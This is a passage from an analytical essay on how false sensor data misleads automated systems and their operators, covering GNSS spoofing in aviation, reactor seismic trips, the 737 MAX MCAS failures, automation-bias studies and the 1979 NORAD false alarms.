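The EASA bulletin of July 2026, which is not mandatory, advises airlines to check before take-off that the backups to satellite navigation work and do not depend on satellites. Airlines should also plan routes with other means of navigation and allow fuel for longer approaches. Near an affected area, crews should compare the aircraft's position with ground beacons, watch its calculated position uncertainty and compare satellite time with another clock. If they suspect spoofing, they should follow the manufacturer's instructions and tell air traffic control in standard phrases.

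IATA advises crews to confirm their position with air traffic control before troubleshooting. Controllers can then direct the aircraft by radar, but only if their radar does not rely on the false positions that the aircraft broadcasts. An unofficial industry guide, *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, adds that jamming often precedes spoofing and makes the receiver easier to spoof, so a lost signal can be an early warning.

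The false terrain alert remains the hardest case. *GPS Interference*, a US Federal Aviation Administration presentation, describes the pilot's choice between ignoring the alert and carrying out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. Ignoring it is right if the position is false, but could be fatal if the mountain is real. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) lists common procedures for such alerts as work still to be done that year. The two organisations expect interference to continue for the foreseeable future and rule out a quick technical fix for every type of aircraft.

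The plan also shows that the backup ground beacons may depend on satellites to stay accurate. They can guide aircraft without satellites, but severe interference has disrupted the flights that check their calibration.

#### Accidents with confirmed and suspected causes

Interference contributed to some accidents without necessarily causing them. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft lost GPS near Grozny, abandoned two landing attempts in fog and later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near it. Two experts cited by Hunt believe the aircraft would have landed at Grozny had there been no interference, but neither considers it the primary cause. In May 2026, a small aircraft crashed near Ruidoso, New Mexico, during US military jamming. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a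 Growing Threat in the U.S* reports that the preliminary official report does not establish whether the jamming played a part.

The best-documented case of a ship following a false position involved no attacker. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in June 1995, about 34 hours after leaving Bermuda. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose early in the voyage. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its compass heading and speed, without accounting for wind and current. The ship was about 17 miles off course when it ran aground, having drifted an average of only half a mile per hour.

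The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own estimate, but both relied on the same compass and speed data, so they agreed. Loran-C, an older radio navigation system on board, was working and could have exposed the error.

More recent shipping cases are less certain. Maritime analysts suspected satellite interference when the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, because its broadcast position had jumped beforehand. Interference was also widespread near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025, when the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided, but the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates initially blamed a navigational misjudgement. False positions in broadcast data do not show which instruments the bridge officers were using.

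### When the fallback is the target

A system that distrusts some of its inputs has several possible fallbacks, and an attacker can take advantage of each:

| Fallback | Example | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a source | Ignore the satellite position | The system drops a correct sensor instead |
| Widen the uncertainty | Leave more space between aircraft | Less traffic can pass |
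| Use an older independent source | Navigate by ground beacons | The system relies on less accurate data |
| Slow down | Reduce a ship's speed in a channel | The target is late or stays within reach |
| Hand over | Give control to a person | The person is busy or unprepared |
| Stop | Shut down a reactor | The shutdown itself |

Dropping a source is safe only if the system has identified the right one and the rest are enough to continue. The system can avoid choosing which source to drop by widening its uncertainty instead. Park and colleagues do this by combining the latest fused interval with earlier ones, adjusted for how far the speed could have changed since. The combined interval contains the true speed even if an attacker makes every sensor give as many false readings as the method tolerates. With a 50-reading window, the interval's average width grew from 0.391 to only 0.399 metres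 per second when the robot's speed was very steady, but to 0.540 when the method allowed for larger changes.

In air traffic, the extra margin is physical space. Hunt cites the president of an international pilots' association, who explains that before an Atlantic crossing, controllers may space out aircraft that encountered interference near the Black Sea. Those aircraft may then lose access to the most efficient routes. Finnair went further in 2024 and suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids. These precautions were sensible, but they extended the effects of the interference far beyond the aircraft it had misled.

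Stopping when sensors disagree is often right for a reactor, as long as cooling continues, but an airliner in flight cannot stop. Even for a reactor, stopping may be what the attacker wants, as it is in Libicki's example. Shutting the plant down whenever its seismometers disagree would make that attack easier, because the attacker would only need to create a disagreement, not fake a convincing earthquake.

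A better rule treats disagreement between sensors separately from evidence of danger. If one seismometer reports strong shaking and three others work normally and report none, the plant can ignore the outlier, alert its staff and keep running under a stricter limit on how long the fault may last. Whether the plant shuts down still depends on the voting rule.

Designers also have to decide when to readmit a source the system has stopped trusting. If a false signal lasting one minute makes a receiver unusable for the next 30 minutes, an attacker could keep satellite navigation out of use by transmitting about 3 percent of the time. Readmitting the source at once would shorten the outage but could let the false position back in. It is safer to wait until the source has agreed with an independent one for several minutes, and not to let it correct the independent source during that time.

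## Which decisions should machines take, and which should people take?

Libicki's second safeguard was to divide decisions wisely between people and machines, but he did not explain how. Several steps lead from a sensor reading to an action, and a designer can automate each to a different degree.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for this choice. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. At a reactor, for example, instruments might record shaking and a computer might check it against a limit, while an operator decides whether to shut down. If the operator presses the shutdown button, machinery inserts the control rods.

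An older and still influential scale has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. If the scale is divided into four stages instead, a designer can automate the analysis and leave the choice to a person. That person still depends on the analysis and therefore on the sensor readings behind it.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex plants. It is therefore safer to use the framework as a checklist for designers than to use it to predict how a crew will perform.

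### Time, cost, reversibility and evidence

A machine has to take a decision when there isn't enough time for a person to look at the evidence. ShakeAlert sends its earthquake alerts without human review for this reason. An intercontinental missile takes long enough to arrive that officers can compare satellite and radar data before deciding.

Who should decide also depends on whether a miss or a false alarm would do more harm. If a miss would be far worse, either a machine or a person should be able to act alone. Several people and several kinds of evidence should have to agree before an action that could be catastrophic if the alarm were false, such as a nuclear launch.

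People can let a machine act on its own more often if they can easily undo its mistakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Seismic Instrumentation System and Its Use in Post-earthquake Decision Making* (2021) describes how Japan's railways and nuclear plants use earthquake warnings differently for this reason. A railway company's warning system automatically stopped bullet trains during the great earthquake of March 2011. The Onagawa nuclear plant also receives early warnings, but only announces them over loudspeakers. Trains can restart soon after a false alarm, whereas a reactor takes much longer.

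A person adds most when they have evidence that has not passed through the machine. Operators in a control room can check a seismic alarm by feeling whether the floor is moving, but an operator in another city who sees only the alarm cannot.

### Joint and separate authority

Suppose a machine and a person both watch for the same dangerous event. In a given period, the machine has a 0.01 chance of a false alarm if there is no event and a 0.02 chance of a miss if there is one. The person is less accurate, with a 0.05 chance of a false alarm and a 0.10 chance of a miss. Their mistakes are independent because the person has separate evidence.

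If both must agree before the system acts, the chances are

false alarm: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

miss: 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.118.

If either may act alone, they are

false alarm: 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595

miss: 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002.

Compared with letting the machine decide alone, joint authority makes false alarms 20 times rarer but misses almost six times as common. Separate authority makes misses rarer but false alarms more common.

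Now suppose that the person sees only the machine's display and confirms 90 percent of its false alarms. Under joint authority the chance of a false alarm is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is 18 times the figure for a person with independent evidence. If this person also confirms 90 percent of the genuine alarms, the chance of a miss is still 0.118. Adding this person therefore barely reduces false alarms, but causes as many extra misses as adding a person with independent evidence would.

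In a semantic attack, the machine's mistake is no longer a matter of chance. The last two columns of the table assume that the attacker completely controls what the machine reports but has not reached the person's own evidence:

| Who can act | False alarm | Miss | False alarm if an attacker fakes an event | Miss if an attacker hides an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
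| Person alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both must agree | 0.0005 | 0.118 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Either may act | 0.0595 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both must agree, but the person sees only the display | 0.009 | 0.118 | 0.9 | 1 |

Joint authority, where the person and the machine must both agree to act, protects well against a faked event, but an attacker who silences the machine can block every response. Separate authority, where either can act alone, lets the person respond to an event hidden from the machine, but an attacker can cause a false alarm at will.

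Leaving attacks aside, the better arrangement depends on how often the event occurs and what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance of an event in a given period, *a* and *m* are the chances of a false alarm and a miss, and *F* and *M* are their costs, the average cost per period is

(1 − *p*)*aF* + *pmM*.

Suppose an event occurs in one period out of a thousand. Joint authority is best if a miss does less than about 97 times as much harm as a false alarm, and separate authority is best if a miss does more than about 2,750 times as much. Between those limits, the machine does best alone. Adding a person can therefore make an ordinary system worse, even if that person has independent evidence. The argument for adding a person is stronger if an attack on the machine is likely.

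#### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists studied the same trade-off in companies and whole economies. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways to organise people who judge projects and who sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several people can approve it alone.

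If two people each approve a certain kind of project with probability *q*, their chances of approving it together are

hierarchy: *q*²

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − *q*)².

When *q* is between 0 and 1, the hierarchy's figure is lower than *q* and the polyarchy's is higher. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones. If we treat acting on an alarm as approving a project, joint authority is a hierarchy and separate authority is a polyarchy.

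Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, added committees, which approve a project if enough members agree, as in *k*-of-*n* voting. They also included the cost of each evaluation. In an emergency, the delay from getting a second opinion also counts.

The amount of attention required also differs. In the example above, a person who only confirms the machine's alarms looks at about one period in 90, while a person who may act alone has to watch all the time for the system to achieve the low chance of a miss shown in the table.

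### Shutting down a reactor for an earthquake

Countries divide the decision in Libicki's example in different ways. The table uses the IAEA's information, mostly from a survey of member states. It gives accelerations in *g*, the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface:

| Country or plant | Response to strong shaking |
|---|---|
| Japan | Automatic shutdown at every plant |
| Diablo Canyon, United States | Automatic at 0.35 *g*, if two of three sensors agree |
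| Most other US plants | No automatic shutdown for shaking as such |
| Kakrapar and Narora, India | Automatic at 0.1 *g* |
| Tianwan, China | Automatic, if two of four sensors agree |
| South Korea | Plan after 2011 for automatic shutdown at 0.18 *g* or more |

The main argument for an automatic shutdown, or trip, is time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated in *Item D-1* that a seismic trip could stop the reactor 5 to 20 seconds before other effects of the earthquake would. An early trip reduces the heat and pressure the plant must handle during the shaking. It can also insert the control rods before the strongest shaking bends the core slightly and slows the rods.

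Operators could hardly use those seconds. When an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan in 2007, one shift supervisor held on to his desk while colleagues crouched on the floor. A few seconds later, alarms from two independent systems showed that the reactor had shut down. The supervisor recalled that this confirmation calmed everyone and let them get on with other work.

At Onagawa in March 2011, the earthquake shook the plant so hard that operators could not stand, and ceiling boards and lights fell around them. All three reactors shut down automatically. The staff then had to deal with a fire and, about 40 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami. The IAEA concludes that automatic shutdowns reduce the burden on operators. The accounts of that day come from plant staff and the company that runs Onagawa, who had reason to present the response well, but it is clearly hard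 to assess a reactor during such strong shaking.

#### The case for leaving it to operators

The IAEA considers automatic trips rarely justifiable where earthquakes are weak and infrequent, and unsuitable where other equipment causes a lot of vibration. A trip also disturbs the reactor, and that disturbance and the shaking together may strain a plant more than running at full power through the earthquake. A country with a small electricity grid may also badly need the plant's output during the emergency.

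The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered requiring seismic trips but dropped the idea because of the cost. It put the cost at $55 million for 129 plants and the benefit at 790 person-rem avoided over the plants' remaining lives (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose summed over a population). That is about $70,000 for each person-rem avoided, when the agency was willing to pay $2,000. The estimate favoured the trips, since it assumed that an early shutdown would prevent every accident of the relevant kinds that an earthquake might start.

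The calculation used earthquake frequencies for one site, Zion in Illinois, so it is weak evidence about California or Japan. An earlier study for the NRC found that an automatic trip would cut the frequency of core damage from earthquakes to about a third at a hypothetical plant. The two results are compatible, because cutting a very small risk to a third prevents very little harm. Neither study covers an attacker who fakes or hides an earthquake.

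A reactor without a seismic trip may still shut down automatically during an earthquake. When an earthquake struck the North Anna plant in Virginia in 2011, the plant's ordinary protection system detected an unusual change in the nuclear reaction and stopped both reactors. Inspectors found no damage to the fuel or the inside of the reactors, and the plant resumed operation about three months later.

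People still depend on instruments when the decision is left to them. At one plant, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and part of the seismic alarm panel had no battery backup. The panel did not work for about eight seconds, including the roughly three seconds of strong shaking. The operators therefore could not promptly tell whether the shaking had exceeded the limit for continued operation.

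#### What a false earthquake would do

If an attacker falsified enough sensors to signal an earthquake at a plant that relies on manual shutdown, operators would have an excellent independent check, because they could feel that the building wasn't shaking. An automatic trip can't use that evidence. But requiring operators to confirm every trip would use up the 5 to 20 seconds available, just when a real earthquake made it hardest for them to respond.

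Where strong earthquakes are likely, the better choice is an automatic trip that requires signals from several sensors and that operators can also start by hand. Japan's experience is encouraging, because its plants have tripped repeatedly in real earthquakes and the IAEA knows of no false seismic trip there. Most Japanese plants set the trip fairly high, at 50 to 90 percent of the weaker of the two earthquakes used in their design. Shaking that strong may well have damaged power lines already, so losing the reactor's output matters less. Diablo Canyon, however, had false trips in its early years. We can't tell from either record how the sensors would perform against someone trying to deceive them.

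Several reactors on one site may share a seismic trip signal. The IEC standard warns that a false signal could stop them all at once and might bring down a small national grid. An attacker would gain far more from faking this signal than from stopping one reactor, so sharing it deserves caution even though it is convenient.

Machines and people can divide the decision to shut down a nuclear reactor by the severity of the event, as in South Korea. Park and Kim (2019), in *Safety review and action for earthquake in nuclear power plants*, describe monitoring equipment that automatically shuts down the reactor above a set level of vibration. After the earthquake of September 2016, operators manually shut down four reactors at the Wolsong plant because the shaking had exceeded the limit for continued operation. Power Magazine's *South Korean Nuclear Plants Shut Down After Record Earthquake* describes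 this as a precaution.

Such a decision can take longer, so a computer can help without taking it over. Power Magazine describes an upgrade that automatically collects the seismic records, calculates whether the shaking exceeded the limit, and displays the result to the operators. This automates the first two of the four stages and leaves the choice to people.

Restarting the reactor, unlike stopping it, is not urgent, so people have time to inspect the plant first. They should use it, because a mistaken restart could be dangerous. A sensible arrangement lets either the machine or the operators stop the reactor, but allows a restart only when the sensors no longer indicate danger and the operators have found the plant sound.

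### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's flight software could repeat a decision that the pilots had just reversed. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too large. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS.

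According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the crews' corrections did not end the problem because MCAS could reactivate after each one. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. A pilot could move it back with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column.

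The pilots' veto thus lasted five seconds. Suppose a crew has a 95 percent chance of fully correcting each command, independent of the others. The chance of correcting ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, and the chance of correcting twenty is about 36 percent. The real chances were not independent, since tired and confused pilots may get worse with each command.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Lion Air crew took longer, and Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. The Indonesian investigators' list of nine contributing factors, reproduced by the accident archive BAAA, includes the assumptions about pilots.

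The crew also lacked the information they needed to use their authority. The flight manuals did not explain MCAS. The aircraft had a second sensor, but neither the software nor the pilots could use it to check the first. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and the warning might have helped technicians find the fault after an earlier flight.

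Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the Ethiopian crash. In their final report, Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause and described the system as making the dive unrecoverable, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. French investigators at the BEA (2023) agreed that MCAS contributed but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. The NTSB also concluded that the sensor had lost its vane in flight, most likely after hitting a bird.

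Even if the NTSB is right about the crew, the design was poor because it relied mainly on the pilots' speed and skill to protect against one bad sensor. The FAA required a redesign so that safe flight no longer depends on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The new software compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once each time they indicate a steep angle, and limits how far it can move the stabiliser. The sensor warning became standard on all aircraft, and pilots received new procedures and training.

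The software switches MCAS off if the sensors disagree, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is false, but that hardly matters here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. On Lufthansa flight 1829, however, two frozen sensors agreed. The limit on movement is therefore as important as the second sensor, because it leaves the pilots in control even if both readings are false.

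### Rules that require people to decide

Some rules reserve certain decisions for people, however accurate the machine is. The strictest apply to nuclear weapons. Under the US two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other. Crews in missile launch centres also work in pairs.

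Requiring two people to act together protects against one disloyal or confused person, but it doesn't test whether an attack warning is true. Two launch officers who receive a valid order have no satellite or radar data. They can check that the order is genuine, much as a digital signature shows who sent a reading, but not whether the president gave it because of a false alarm. The people who assess the warning have to check that before the president gives an order.

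Nuclear-armed states have also made political commitments about artificial intelligence. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, which covers the information that leaders receive as well as the choice itself. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Of the four stages, their statement covers only the choice, so a leader could keep full control of it and still rely on false information assembled by software. Other countries have no reliable way to verify such commitments.

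Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check on remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, which removes the check from some of the cases where a false match does the most harm. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

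#### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of such rules object that people may approve whatever the machine proposes. The people deciding may have too little time, no other evidence, or good reason to expect the machine to be right, and they may have to explain a rejection but not an approval. People also tend to follow automated aids too readily, which is known as automation bias. The AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this bias.

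Adding a second reviewer may not prevent the machine's mistakes from being accepted. Suppose the machine has wrongly matched two faces, and two people review the match independently. If each has a 5 percent chance of accepting it, both will accept it 0.25 percent of the time. If each has a 90 percent chance, both will accept it 81 percent of the time. Even careful reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, because two faces similar enough to fool the software may also fool both of them. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately also failed on the same difficult cases.

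The Act's requirement that the two reviewers work separately therefore matters as much as the requirement that there be two. A second reviewer adds more if they cannot see the first one's answer, and more if they check where the person was instead of looking at the same photographs again. The objection is a good reason to give reviewers evidence and time, but a weaker reason to remove them. Even a reviewer who rejects one false match in ten prevents some mistakes, and is worth keeping if the delay and the rejected genuine matches do no more harm than those mistakes would have.

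If a person must approve a decision but cannot realistically assess it, the designer can blame that person when something goes wrong. The dispute over the Ethiopian crew shows how hard it can be afterwards to separate a pilot's mistake from a design that demanded too much of the pilot.

### When a machine should be able to stop a person

People make mistakes too, and some intend harm. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet over the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. A machine that blocked any command to fly a working aircraft into a mountain could have prevented the crash.

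Such a veto is a form of joint authority in which the roles are reversed, so the person proposes an action and the machine has to permit it. With the figures used earlier, requiring both to agree made wrong actions much rarer but blocked 11.8 percent of the right ones. A machine veto therefore suits actions that can safely wait, such as opening a reactor's containment or starting a train. It is riskier for an action a pilot may need within seconds.

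A machine that relies on sensors to decide when to overrule people also gives an attacker a new target. When a false satellite position triggers a terrain warning, a pilot can still weigh it against other evidence. If the system could enforce the warning, the crew could not stop an unnecessary climb. The stall protection on Lufthansa flight 1829 overruled the co-pilot in a similar way.

Some vetoes avoid this weakness because they do not depend on readings from the outside world. Many US nuclear weapons contain an electronic lock that prevents their crews from arming them without the right code. The lock does not detect attacks, so a false radar echo or infrared signal cannot open it directly. A false alarm could still persuade the people who control the codes to release them.

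## Do people notice false readings that machines accept?

The human oversight that Libicki hoped for works best if a person can compare the data with an independent channel, a source of evidence that does not pass through the equipment or data being checked. Without one, the person can only judge whether the reported event is plausible.

### Comparing a drone's camera with the map

Researchers at Duke University tested Libicki's idea with simulated drones. A drone's camera does not depend on GPS, so an operator can compare the ground it shows with the drone's location on the map. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, asked 36 people aged 19 to 34 to do this while supervising several drones at once.

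Each person completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and six warnings of possible GPS spoofing, the other with six drones and nine warnings. They also had to steer the drones around hazard areas and count road intersections at each target. A real attack turned a drone at least 30 degrees off course, and a warning followed 10 to 20 seconds later. Seven of the 15 warnings were false. If the operators decided a warning was real, they could take control of the drone and send it home.

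The operators recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and 84 percent of the false warnings, without special training in spotting attacks. In 65 percent of the 72 sessions, they judged more than 80 percent of the warnings correctly, making at most one mistake. Twelve people lost at least one drone through a wrong judgement. The paper gives this as 17 percent of participants, but 12 out of 36 is a third, and 17 percent fits 12 out of the 72 sessions.

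Doubling the number of drones more than tripled the damage from hazard areas but did not significantly affect the detection of attacks. People who spent more time counting intersections detected fewer attacks. Those who took longer to judge a warning were also right less often, perhaps because difficult cases take longer. Experience with video games helped, although only two participants played daily.

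Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, analysed 641 of these location checks. Operators compared road patterns in 59 percent of them and were wrong 15 percent of the time. They were wrong more often when they relied on terrain (20.4 percent) or on landmarks such as distinctive buildings (19.3 percent). Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, found two main ways of working through a check, with no significant difference in accuracy.

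These results support Libicki, but the conditions made the attacks easier to notice. The warnings told people when to look and which drone to check, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice an attack unprompted. The attacks were also large. A drone flying 30 degrees off course is 500 metres to the side after one kilometre, whereas an error of one degree would put it only 17 metres away, where the camera picture might look much the same.

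More than half the warnings in the experiment were real, which is unlikely outside a laboratory, and about 85 percent of the operators' "attack" verdicts were correct. If only 100 of 10,000 warnings were real, operators with the same error rates would correctly identify 78 attacks but also report 1,584 that had not happened. Fewer than 5 percent of their "attack" verdicts would then be correct, and they would recall many drones that were not under attack.

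Elfar and colleagues tried to make the checks more useful by choosing where and when to ask for them. In their computer model, an attacker pushes the drone off course a little at a time. The model plans routes on which the drone's true and reported positions should look different, then schedules the checks. In one simulated mission, the operator needed more than four checks to guarantee the drone any chance of reaching the target under the worst possible attack. In a separate test, people had to choose which of two pictures they were less likely to confuse with a target. Those with very little time mostly picked the upper picture without inspecting the lower one.

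This assumes that the attacker cannot alter the video. If the attacker could make the camera show the landscape at the false position, the comparison would appear to confirm that position.

### When the whole display is false

*Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* describes what can happen when an operator has only falsified data. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and the Israel Electric Corporation ran its tests in the company's laboratory, where 11 controllers operated switches on two simulated power lines. The simulated readings were based on measurements from the real network.

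In one scenario, the operator's screen showed no current or voltage along one line, although power was flowing normally. The readings looked like an ordinary fault, so the operator took unnecessary steps to restore the supply. A more elaborate attack also reversed the operator's commands, so that an order to close a switch opened it, while the screen showed the result the operator expected. By the end, the screen showed a line back in service when the simulated customers had no power. In a third scenario, the attacker produced the same false fault with less control over the network traffic.

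*Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* reports that the attacks fooled the operator in every scenario. It counts scenarios rather than operators, so it doesn't show what proportion of people such an attack would fool. But there is a simple reason to expect that proportion to be high. If a false fault produces exactly the same display as a real one, and the operator has no other evidence, then

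P(operator acts | false fault) = P(operator acts | real fault).

An operator who responds to 98 percent of real faults of this kind will also respond to 98 percent of perfect imitations. Better training in handling faults makes the operator more likely to respond to both, and so easier to exploit. A second operator at the same screen has the same problem. A telephone call to a customer on the power line would be more useful, because the customer knows whether the lights are on.

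The researchers recommend protecting the messages with cryptography, which would stop the attacks they tested because all of them altered data in transit.

Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, changed the centrifuges' operating settings in a pattern that damaged them, while sending normal status messages to the operators' screens. The screens therefore gave the operators no reason to investigate. Damaged centrifuges would have been independent evidence of a problem, but only after the attack had begun to succeed.

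### Why people follow an aid they could check

Even people who have independent evidence may not use it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a 1999 paper, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) summarises. In a simple flight simulation, 80 students had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges and press a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map.

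Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a false instruction on another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the averages from which these percentages follow:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
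|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
| 6 that the aid missed | 59% | 97% |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 35% | about 100% |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

Automation bias led to both misses and wrong actions. Only one student followed none of the six false instructions, and 23 percent followed all of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them with the many events it got right.

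On average, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong. If the students had trusted it equally throughout, it would have stopped improving their overall accuracy once it was wrong on about 20 percent of events. An attacker can do harm at a much lower error rate by making the aid wrong only when it matters most, so an aid that improves average performance can still make a semantic attack easier.

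The students underrated the aid, estimating that it detected about 81 percent of events when it detected 94 percent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Telling people that a machine is fallible may therefore do little if they still leave the checking to it.

#### Pilots in simulators

Trained professionals can also act on false readings. Aviation Today describes a study in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire, none of which accompanied the message. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would have been safer to leave the engine running.

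In another study, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those with paper checklists. The automatic equipment seems to have changed how much evidence crews wanted before acting.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, which is a reason for caution about any crew's later account of why it believed an alarm.

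#### What training and a second person changed

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told, as usual, that they could check the aid, and others were told that they must. A third group learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. For half the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

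Explaining the bias was the only measure that clearly helped. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training and 3.31 among those told they must check. But they still followed 43 percent, and they missed as many unannounced events as the others. This would fit with the training making people question instructions but not watch the gauges more closely when no instruction came.

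Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second person had a significant effect. The second person also had to do arithmetic, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from working in pairs, but probably not one large enough to halve the number of false instructions followed. The result weakens the case for a second reviewer who watches the same aid while busy with other work, but the experiment did not test a reviewer with separate evidence.

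Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that training and new procedures do not address all the causes of over-reliance on alerting systems. A person who expects an alarm for every problem may stop looking for problems between alarms, even if they know the alarm is imperfect. One remedy is to schedule comparisons with an independent channel at fixed or random times, whether or not an alarm has sounded. These comparisons take attention, and on the Duke drones they would have left less time for counting intersections and avoiding hazards.

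More recent work suggests that automation bias also affects experts who use newer AI systems. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience. Li and colleagues describe trustworthy interaction between people and machines that act in the physical world as an overlooked challenge.

### The American missile false alarms of 1979 and 1980

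Unlike the utility's operator, American officers had independent evidence, because their command posts received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD.

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre called William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the west coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected the old rocket body mentioned earlier.

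The duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. Odom told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the officer had decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) made the episode better known. The officer's judgement was sound, but it depended on having a second radar and enough time to wait.

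#### 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, a simulated Soviet attack from a test program appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display matched what officers would have expected from an all-out attack. The simulated attack also appeared at several command centres, which made a local fault seem unlikely. But the centres were all showing the same false data from NORAD, so their agreement did not confirm that the attack was real.

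Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. According to Brown, officers noticed such contradictions within about a minute and judged the attack false in under six minutes. No nuclear-armed aircraft went on alert.

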